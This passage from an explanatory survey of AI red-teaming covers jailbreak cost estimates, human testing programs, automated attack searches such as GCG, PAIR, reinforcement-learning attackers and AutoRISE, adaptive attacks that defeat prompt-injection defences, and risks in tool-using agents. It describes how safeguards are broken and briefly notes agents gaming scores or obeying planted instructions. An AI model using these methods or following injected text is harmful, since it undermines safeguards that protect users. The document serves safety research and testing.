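The researchers don't apply this correction to the counts or average costs in the table. Each average is the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They do apply the correction to a second estimate, which models an attacker who screens variants one by one and stops after confirming one universal jailbreak. Outside biology, that attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. Where the random search found nothing, they give a lower limit of about $14,200.

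FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the gap between models at more than a hundredfold, but it compares two different measures, the $58 average and the $14,000 limit. The gap is still large on the second estimate alone, with the two stronger models costing at least 70 to 140 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the area.

The choice of measure matters more when comparing areas. In the announcement, cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest area, with an average cost of $24, but on the second estimate it is the most expensive of the four areas where the search succeeded. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were close copies of each other. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the second estimate, the dollar figures changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is the more useful result. All the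 figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the work of building one.

The companies have released newer models since July. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported a one-attempt break rate on chemical weapons of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't show whether the gap FAR.AI measured has narrowed, because a model that rarely fails on a single attempt may still have a universal jailbreak that someone could find and reuse.

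### Looking for the best attack in every cell

Random sampling leaves most cells of a large grid empty, and a search that rewards only success keeps returning to the same few cells. Quality-diversity search keeps the strongest attack it has found for each cell, even if attacks in other cells are stronger. Samvelyan and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming, whose grid had kinds of risk on one axis and styles of attack on the other.

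In each cycle, the search picks an attack from the grid and a cell to aim for, and a language model rewrites the attack to fit that cell. The program sends the new version to the target, and a judge compares the response with the one that the cell's current attack produced. The cell keeps whichever attack produced the more harmful response. In the shop's grid, an attack that falsely claims a manager's approval might be rewritten in another language. An attack that fails in one cell can also lead to one that succeeds in another, which a search for a single best attack would miss because it discards weak attacks.

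Ferret, a successor from the same year, generates several candidate attacks in each cycle and chooses among them with a scoring model. Later work, including ASPIRE, has extended the goal of variety to agents. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind rewards Gemini 4's red-teaming system for new techniques rather than new wordings.

Instead of using a grid, other researchers reward attacks for being far from earlier ones in an embedding. They don't have to list the techniques first, but their scores are easier to inflate. Damianakis and Psounis point to evidence that attackers can raise such scores by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words at the start, which would earn nothing in a grid of techniques. However, a filled cell in a grid may contain an attack that barely works, so a team should report how often each cell's attack succeeds as well as how many cells it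 filled.

### What a list of techniques leaves out

Tests built from a list of techniques miss any technique that isn't on it. A team that drew up its grid before the poetry study might well have had no column for verse, and could have filled every cell without finding that weakness. Artificial Analysis includes a test of whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques" in its index, and a model could pass it and still fail under an uncommon one. Lists also grow, so coverage of 31 techniques out of 34 may become 31 out of 50 without any change in the test or the model. Teams can reduce the problem by reserving part of the budget for testers who ignore the list, and by adding to the list whatever those testers find.

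A list of fixed attacks also omits adaptive ones, which an attacker revises repeatedly based on the target's responses. Timm and colleagues excluded these because of their cost, since each needs its own search against the live model. Their follow-up messages aren't adaptive, because the text stays the same whatever the model replies. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed attacks. A month earlier, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) had concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

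AutoPI's results give some idea of how much a fixed test can miss. AgentDojo's template, sent once and unchanged, succeeded in 10.4% of the scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B. When AutoPI could rewrite the template up to 600 times in response to failures, the success rate rose to 68.2%. Both the rewriting and the extra tries contributed to the increase. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, which resists prompt injection much better, the same procedure raised the number of successes only from four to six out of 97.

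## Finding attacks with human testers

A tester who reads a refusal, guesses what caused it and tries something else is carrying out an adaptive attack. Human testers can also notice harms that nobody listed in advance. But they are slow and expensive, and each way of recruiting them excludes some people.

| Testers | What they tend to find | Main costs | What or whom this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
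| In-house specialists | Weaknesses that depend on how the product is built | Salaries | Languages, professions and regions missing from the staff |
| Subject experts | Answers that would really help someone do harm | Fees, and access before release | Harms outside their subject |
| Government testers | Ways to misuse a model for weapons or cyberattacks | Public money and scarce specialists | Everyday harms, and systems the developer won't share |
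| Public contests | A large number of attacks in many styles | Prizes and a safe platform | People without spare time, and models too risky to expose |
| Paid bounties | Serious flaws in products already in use | Rewards, and staff to check reports | Harms outside the bounty's rules |
| Affected communities | Stereotypes, insults and bad advice that outsiders miss | Pay, translation and time to build trust | Most technical attacks |

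### Microsoft's own team and its outside help

In-house testers can read the system prompt, question the engineers and repeat an attack the day after a fix. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested over 100 products. Simple attacks often worked, so the team rarely needed the mathematical methods common in research papers. Some weaknesses lay outside the model. One video-processing product contained an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources.

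The team uses software to send prompts in bulk but relies on people to assess answers in specialist fields such as medicine, to test in other languages and cultures, and to decide whether a chatbot has responded well to someone in distress. The paper describes cases but doesn't give failure rates, so its advice is based mostly on the team's experience.

By July 2026, Microsoft was arguing that no internal team could cover all the expertise, languages and regional knowledge that testing requires. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which has two parts. The first gave unconditional gifts to eighteen university labs on six continents, including $25,000 to a lab at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). These gifts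 protect the labs' independence but don't oblige them to test Microsoft products. Only the second part, a network of outside specialists, will add people to Microsoft's own tests, in areas its staff don't know well. The announcement doesn't give the network's size or any findings.

### Testers with access before release

OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. An early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier pre-release models had usually refused under the same conditions. SecureBio delivered its first findings after four days, and OpenAI then supplied an updated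 version that refused every request in that test. SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before the release.

The versions with full safeguards refused these requests throughout, so a tester with only a customer's access would have seen nothing wrong, even though one of the two layers of protection was barely working. The exercise took 18 days, which is enough time to run prepared tests but leaves little to invent new attacks.

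Government testers may also get early access, and can draw on knowledge from the security services. The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British institute pays staff below senior level up to £145,000, and many of its employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. It focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, so it is unlikely to find that a chatbot gives poor benefits advice.

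The Institute has no regulatory power and depends on companies for access. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Later that year, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Institute also keeps much of its research private, which makes the research harder for outsiders to check or learn from.

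### How many hours an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's red team measures a system's safeguards partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack, although the two attacks worked about equally well.

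The head of the red team gave more figures in a talk that same month. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, stressed how much the time varies even among recent systems:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One system, other harms against biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent systems from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

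Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' spending on defences, such as separate classifiers, and not to models becoming more intelligent. The Institute's data from a public contest support this. A model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$). Companies have put much of their effort into biology, which may also be easier to protect because a filter can block more when a topic has fewer legitimate uses.

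By December 2025, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In spring 2026, it also broke GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse. The jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

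It would be a mistake to conclude that safeguards had become slightly weaker since the seven-hour result. The two tests covered different harms, and finding an attack also involves luck. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break and a tester has the same small chance of success in every minute. The probability that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is then

$$P(t_2 \ge r\,t_1) = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

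A search that took seven hours instead of six would be almost no evidence of a real difference between systems, because luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, 46% of the time. Luck would produce a gap at least as large as the tenfold one between providers 9% of the time, and one at least as large as the 40-fold one between the first two systems about 2% of the time. These figures are rough and assume one search per system. In the 10-minute case, the testers already knew the attack, so they hardly had to search.

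Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", since they depend on the testers' knowledge and tools. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. When The New York Times visited in May 2026, four experts were trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. After it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. An hour of automated prompting includes far more attempts than an hour of typing by hand. Davies adds that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improve, so a safeguard that hasn't changed could look weaker every year.

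A team can correct for some of this by attacking an old, unchanged system again with its new tools. If the old system now takes half as long to break, better testing probably explains much of any drop in the times for new systems. The team should also report how many people worked on the attack, which attacks they already knew, and how many prompts they sent. Even then, the hours measure only how long it takes to find an attack. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes.

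### Contests, bounties and the public

At DEF CON in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models and produced more than 17,000 conversations, according to the organisers' report. Each person had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges, which ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting the model to state something false. The models are now obsolete, but the exercise showed that companies could open their systems to a large public test.

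Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that also tests models privately for leading AI developers, has run public contests on its Arena platform since September 2024. According to its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, contestants in the first one broke some open models from Chinese labs within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break but usually lasted no more than about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

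A later public contest with the UK AI Security Institute gives a better idea of scale. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, which produced over 62,000 harmful behaviours. The article presents these as the Institute's own tests, but the figures match the contest's. About 3% of attempts succeeded, but every model failed at least once.

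Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, on prompt injection against AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Contestants work in simulated environments, so an agent they hijack can't do real damage. They must also supervise any agent they use. Gray Swan does not appear to have published results by early December.

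About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's online community. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The relaunched Arena therefore has beginners' challenges and training certificates. It offers only models with their safeguards on. Tests of unprotected models take place in private arenas, where Gray Swan vets participants and has them sign nondisclosure agreements.

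A bounty has no fixed end date and pays only for valid findings. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The average was about $7,900 per report, and the largest reward was $200,000. These figures cover all of Microsoft's products, so they don't show the price of an AI jailbreak. Companies can also aim a bounty at one safeguard, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. Unsuccessful hunters usually don't file reports, so a month with few reports could mean that the product is secure or that nobody tried very hard to break it.

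Contests and bounties mostly attract people who enjoy breaking software. Someone who depends on a translated chatbot for medical advice may know much more about how it fails, but is unlikely to enter. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied this problem through 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They argue that such events teach people how AI fails, but let the public judge only systems that companies have already built. They want people's everyday experiences of harm to influence development much earlier. For example, a company could pay a patients' group to help choose which harms to test for before testers write any prompts. This would probably produce fewer dramatic jailbreaks, and counting successful attacks would understate its value.

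### Problems with human testing and some remedies

Rewards can push testers towards easy or showy failures. Bloomberg reported that a student at DEF CON persuaded a model that 9 + 10 = 21, a real error but not a very dangerous one. On Davies' figures for a single system, a flat reward for each universal jailbreak would pay testers about 30 times as much per hour for other harms as for biology. Organisers can set rewards by severity and difficulty, and pay less for repeated uses of one technique. For the hardest goals, they can pay testers for their time, so that testers still earn something when a careful search finds no failures.

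Testers also copy one another, especially when they share a chat server and a public ranking. Copying is realistic, since criminals share methods too, but it narrows coverage. An organiser can keep testers apart in the first round, which gives a better measure of variety, and share the successful attacks in the second, which shows how far others can take them. Adding more experts won't necessarily widen coverage, as FAR.AI's expert mostly improved attacks on weak points that random combinations had also found.

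Some attacks fail when a colleague tries to repeat them, because the model's answers vary or the company has changed the system. If an attack works 20% of the time, five repeats will all fail about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), while 20 repeats will all fail about 1% of the time. Testers should save the whole conversation, the date, the model version and the settings, and a second person should repeat the attack in fresh sessions and report how often it works. Outside testers also need continued access so they can check fixes. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but The Decoder reports that the Institute couldn't verify the result.

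The work can also harm the testers. They may spend days reading about abuse or suicide, and unlike content moderators, they have to think up the requests themselves. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse and colleagues compare testers with actors and conflict photographers, and suggest borrowing their coping methods, such as routines for stepping out of a role. Employers can let testers decline particular subjects without losing pay, limit their hours on the worst material and provide counselling. A judge model can read the answers first, so that people see only those that need a human decision. Contestants and bounty hunters often work alone and without an employer, so organisers should offer them support as well.

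## Finding attacks with automated search

Human testers spend much of their day writing an attack, reading the reply, changing something and trying again. A program can repeat this cycle thousands of times, without the distress that some replies can cause a human tester. But it optimizes for whatever score its designers gave it, even where that score is wrong.

### The loop

Most automated methods are versions of one loop:

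```
attack, best_score, feedback = starting attack, 0, none
while the budget lasts:
    candidate = propose(attack, feedback)
    output = send(candidate, target)
    score, feedback = judge(goal, output)
    if score > best_score:
        attack, best_score = candidate, score
return attack, best_score
```

The budget can be a number of messages, a sum of money or a length of time. A graded score usually helps the search more than a yes or no, because if the target refuses everything, every candidate gets the same "no" and the program has no way to determine which change brought it closer. A program that tries thousands of candidates may also find one that the judge wrongly marks as a success, even though the target produced nothing harmful. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked all their successful attacks by hand.

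The families of methods differ mainly in the "propose" step:

| Family | What the program changes | Access it needs | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Single tokens in a string added to the request | The target's weights | Running the target many times per step |
| Refinement by an attacker model | The wording of one attack | Replies only | Calls to the attacker and the target |
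| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | The attacker model's weights | Replies only, but a great many | Training the attacker |
| Agent that edits attack programs | The code that writes the attacks | Replies only | Calls to targets and judges |

### From model-written questions to trained attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. In their simplest version, the first model wrote half a million questions without feedback, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

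Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, the following year. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the target is likely to open its reply by agreeing. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the added string and $y$ the agreeable opening, the program tries to minimise

$$L(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

The gradient of $L$ estimates how much each possible token swap would help, so the program doesn't have to run the model on every one. It runs the model on a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The search exploits the weakness described earlier, that a reply which starts as an answer tends to continue as one. With its original settings, GCG tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a 20-token string.

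Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can run GCG directly on a closed model. An attacker can instead build the string on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, built strings on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and tried them on a newer one with 8 billion. The strings worked on 15% of the requests, and further search on the small model soon stopped helping. GCG is still a common baseline, but Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable for language models and recommend methods that work on ordinary text.

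PAIR, also from 2023, is the standard example of using an attacker model to refine attacks. The attacker model receives its last attempt, the target's reply and the judge's verdict, then writes a new attempt. AutoPI rewrites a template in much the same way. Other programs keep a population of attacks and have a model produce variations on the best ones. These methods need only the target's replies, so they work on any product that accepts messages.

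A program that refines attacks usually starts over with each goal. Reinforcement learning lets an attacker model keep what it has learned by adjusting its weights so that it writes more attacks like those that succeeded. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model against GPT-4.1 and let it send up to five messages per attack. The trained model succeeded on 91% of the goals in a public benchmark, up from 60% before training. Against three smaller models it had not been trained against, it succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals, depending on the model and benchmark. Models that researchers had stripped of their refusals but not trained to attack succeeded on only 11% to 55% of goals against GPT-4.1, so an attacker model evidently needs skill at writing attacks as well as a willingness to write them.

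### AutoRISE: an agent that rewrites the attack program

All these methods leave the attack program as its designers wrote it. In AutoRISE, which Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, a coding agent rewrites the program. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave the agent (Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6) a single Python file containing nine known attack techniques and the code for choosing and combining them. In each cycle, the agent

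1. reads the last cycle's results, including success rates for each technique and target, the judges' reasons and its own notes
2. writes down a guess about why the score moved, and edits the file to test it
3. runs the new program for five minutes against the targets
4. keeps the edit if the score rose and reverses it if not.

The agent can't touch the code that runs the test and computes the score. Otherwise it could raise the score by making the test easier. Three judge models from different companies vote on each reply, and the score for a cycle is

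$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + n + c + t)$$

Here $r$ is the share of attacks that succeeded, $d$ measures how much the attacks differ from one another, and $n$ is the share of attacks that differ from those in the last three cycles. The term $c$ is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and $t$ is the share of targets that failed at least once.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether rewriting code helps by running three versions of an agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The version that could only change numbers, such as how often to use each technique, averaged a 46% success rate in the last 13 cycles. The version that could also add new techniques as written templates reached 64%, and the one with full control of the program reached 79%. This order is expected, but it comes from a single target.

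In the main experiment, the agent attacked four moderately protected models over 36 cycles. The researchers then selected 200 of its successful attacks and sent them, unchanged, to 11 models. Five of these had not been targets in either of the study's two main searches, although one, GPT-5.2, had served as a judge. On those five, the attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time, 17.0 percentage points more than JBDistill-Bench, the strongest of eight existing attack sets.

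| Model not used as a target in the searches | AutoRISE | JBDistill-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average | 40.0% | 23.0% |

The gain varied a lot between models. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the average falls from 17.0 points to 8.5. That model is a smaller version of GPT-4.1, which the agent had practised on. Both sets of attacks nearly always failed on GPT-5.2, the best protected of the five models.

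A second search of 150 cycles targeted two better-protected models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The nine starting techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time, and the agent eventually programmed two new kinds of attack. The 200 attacks from this search succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini. On GPT-5.2, which the agent had not practised on, they succeeded 8.5% of the time, while no existing set of attacks exceeded 1.4%. All these models are now at least a generation old, but the search is still useful evidence about the method because the agent found what worked only after the familiar techniques had failed.

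Together, the two searches cost $116 and took about 15 hours, and the judges accounted for more than half of the cost. Individual attacks were unreliable. When the researchers sent them again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although the overall success rates barely changed between runs.

### Why an attacker settles on one trick

The two new kinds of attack made up 97% of the successes in AutoRISE's second search, even though the score rewarded variety. Perez and colleagues also ran into a lack of variety in 2022. When they trained their question-writing model with reinforcement learning, it drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

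The arithmetic of the reward explains much of this. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a group of attacks on one goal, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program then computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Attacks with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 attacks out of 16 succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A trick the attacker has used a thousand times earns the same +1.73 as one it has never tried before, and an original attack that narrowly fails is pushed down as hard as a hopeless one.

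Small advantages then compound. Suppose an attacker has two tricks, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50%, and starts by using them equally. If each trick's share in each round is proportional to its successes in the previous one, the odds in favour of the better trick grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 24 rounds they are about 80 to 1. The other trick still works half the time, but the attacker has almost stopped using it, so the developer may never learn about it. Real training is more complicated, but it also shifts toward the more successful trick.

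*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this loss of diversity in three training runs. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and the defender model was also trained as the attacker improved. After 24 updates, the attacker's first attempts succeeded on 58% to 85% of goals, up from 4% or less. The average distance between its attacks on the same goal, measured with text embeddings, had fallen by 37% to 39%. Part of this drop occurred because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the distance fell by 28% to 32%.

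In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested whether attacks narrow because the defender learns to block every other trick. Tava trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, and its attacks still lost 48% of their diversity after 24 updates, compared with 45% when the defender was learning too. By the end of both runs, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words, although attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time. The attacks also narrowed sooner against the unchanging defender, but that may be chance, because Tava ran each version only once and the two runs had already drifted apart before the first defender update, when their settings were still identical.

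### Paying for variety

The obvious remedy is to change the reward. A simple version is

$$R_i = r_i\,(1 + \lambda n_i)$$

where $n_i$ runs from 0 for a copy of an earlier attack to 1 for something entirely new, and $\lambda$ sets how much novelty is worth. In the example above, suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the common trick has a novelty of 0 and the neglected one a novelty of 0.5. The common trick now earns 0.60 per try on average and the neglected one 0.75, so the attacker goes back to it until it too becomes familiar. Multiplying by $r_i$ matters, because an attacker that earned novelty points for failures could collect them by writing nonsense.

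Researchers have tried several ways to make automated attacks more varied. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added a novelty objective to the kind of training that Perez and colleagues had used, and Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks for differing from past attempts. Quality-diversity grids serve the same purpose.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to make the attacks more varied in two ways, both of which keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other left the dominant strategy unchanged, because an attacker can keep rewording the same trick without finding a new one. They suggest rewarding new strategies, but didn't test this. The narrow attacks may also have left the defender, which was trained alongside the attacker, weaker than it could have been. Its failure rate fell from 19% to 5% on a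 standard benchmark, but only from 39% to 24% on a collection of jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style.

A team can also make variety a condition of the search. In December 2025, Wei, Chen and colleagues, in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, described red teaming as the search for a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ that maximises

$$\sum_{p \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j V_j(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{A}| \le N, \quad D(\mathcal{A}) \ge \delta, \quad C(\mathcal{A}) \ge \gamma$$

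$V_j(p)$ measures how badly the target fails in category $j$ when it receives attack $p$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that category. The three conditions limit the number of attacks, require a minimum diversity $D$, and require successes in a minimum share $C$ of the categories. Without the diversity condition, a program could get a high total from a thousand copies of one attack.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, with six categories and a limit of 1,000 attacks, and then removed one condition at a time:

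| Conditions | Weaknesses found | Categories with a success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No diversity condition | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage condition | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |
| No limit on attacks | 52 | 6 of 6 | 0.83 |

The search without a coverage condition would look almost as good as the full search if the number of weaknesses found were the only measure. With the limit removed, the search found five more weaknesses but, judging by the reported efficiency, needed four to five times as many attacks.

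No set of attacks can satisfy the coverage condition if the target is safe in most categories, because $C$ counts the categories in which the target failed. For a well-protected model, it would make more sense to require a minimum number of serious attempts in each category. Some categories are also hard to judge from text alone, such as "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its real aims. Wei and colleagues decline to infer hidden intent from a transcript.

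### Static tests and attackers that adapt

The 200 attacks that Gautam and colleagues selected are a static test. A developer could train a model to refuse all 200, bringing their success rate close to zero, even if AutoRISE would break the same model again in an afternoon. Tests of published defences often have this problem, because the designers use old attacks or a general method, such as GCG, that nobody has adapted to the defence.

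Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted an attack to each of 12 published defences. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a model mutates the best attacks, and a contest with over 500 human participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

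Two of the defences protect an agent from prompt injection, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model itself to ignore injected instructions, but the search raised the attack success rate against it from 2% to 96%. The search also got past three of the four separate filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, although it could see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't. The defence MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

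These results show that a low attack success rate on a static test is little evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts. They don't show that the defences are useless, and Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth having against unsophisticated attackers. Automated search can also miss attacks that people find. On a selected subset of the tests, the human contestants found a successful attack every time and the automated search only 69% of the time, though this compares hundreds of people with one program. Sometimes automated search does better than people. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method had succeeded against classifiers that human testers had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours.

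### What a break costs

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead consider real attackers, who have limited budgets and will go elsewhere if a break costs more than it is worth. Making attacks expensive could therefore protect a system, as could making them rare. Which view is more useful depends on the threat model, since a day of computing may well deter someone who wants to write a defamatory article but not a state that wants a weapon.

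Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion to process 300 tokens. They add up the operations used by the target, the attacker model and the judge, and plot the share of requests broken so far against the average amount spent. One useful number from this curve is the amount of computing at which an attack has broken half of the requests. They calculated it for two sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, allowing each attack up to ten tries:

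| Attack | Trillions of operations to break half, 0.5 billion parameters | The same, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten tries, small and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99%, 94% |
| Attacker model (PAIR) | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99%, 97% |
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99%, 73% |

On the small model, the three success rates are identical, but GCG costs more than twice as much as the templates. On the large model, it costs about 18 times as much, so a sensible attacker would use the templates, and a developer who tested only with GCG would overestimate the model's safety.

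Most of the apparent benefit of size comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model. GCG needed 20 times as much compute to attack the larger of the two models, but that model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much arithmetic. The number of steps increased only a little. Someone attacking a commercial product doesn't pay for that compute directly, so the number of messages or the bill in dollars, as in FAR.AI's estimates, is a better measure for them.

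Plotting the whole curve also reveals differences that a single success rate can hide. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. Against PAIR, the ordinary version held up better when the attacker used little effort, and the safety-trained version held up better when the attacker used more. The extra training raised GCG's success rate from 36% to 67%, perhaps because it included only attacks in natural language. The effort needed to break the safety-trained version with templates also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. These are all small models, and GCG ran for only ten steps, compared with 500 originally.

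*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a simpler, single-number measure. A success on the first step counts as 1, and later successes count for less, down to a minimum of 0.8. This is easy to report, but a model that always complies at the last permitted step scores 80%, the same as one that complies immediately with 80% of requests and never with the rest. A developer would probably want to treat those two models very differently.

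Every such figure also depends on whether it includes the cost of finding the attacks. Finding them with AutoRISE cost $116, while trying the finished set on another model costs $1 to $3. An attacker who copies someone else's set doesn't have to pay the $116.

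## Testing agents that use tools

Most of the attacks described so far try to make a model write something harmful, which a person would then have to use. An agent is a model that can act by itself. It picks a tool, such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line, reads the result, and repeats this until the job is done. It may have sent money or deleted files before anyone reads its report. Testers therefore have to judge what the agent did and make sure that a failure during the test does no real damage.

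### What changes when a system acts

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. While tidying a company's files, it might copy a customer list into a new folder and later make that folder public so a contractor can open it. A judge that looked at one step at a time could approve both steps.

Long tasks also expose an agent to more attacks. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of obeying each planted instruction and reads 100 of them, the chance that it obeys at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

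Hostile text can arrive through anything the agent reads. Damianakis and Psounis list retrieved documents, web pages, emails, tool results, stored memory and messages from other agents. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites an attack in which attackers needed only an emailed invitation to locate the victim, steal data and turn on a boiler. Protecting one entry point may not protect another. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise instructions planted in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted in.

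### One scenario from start to finish

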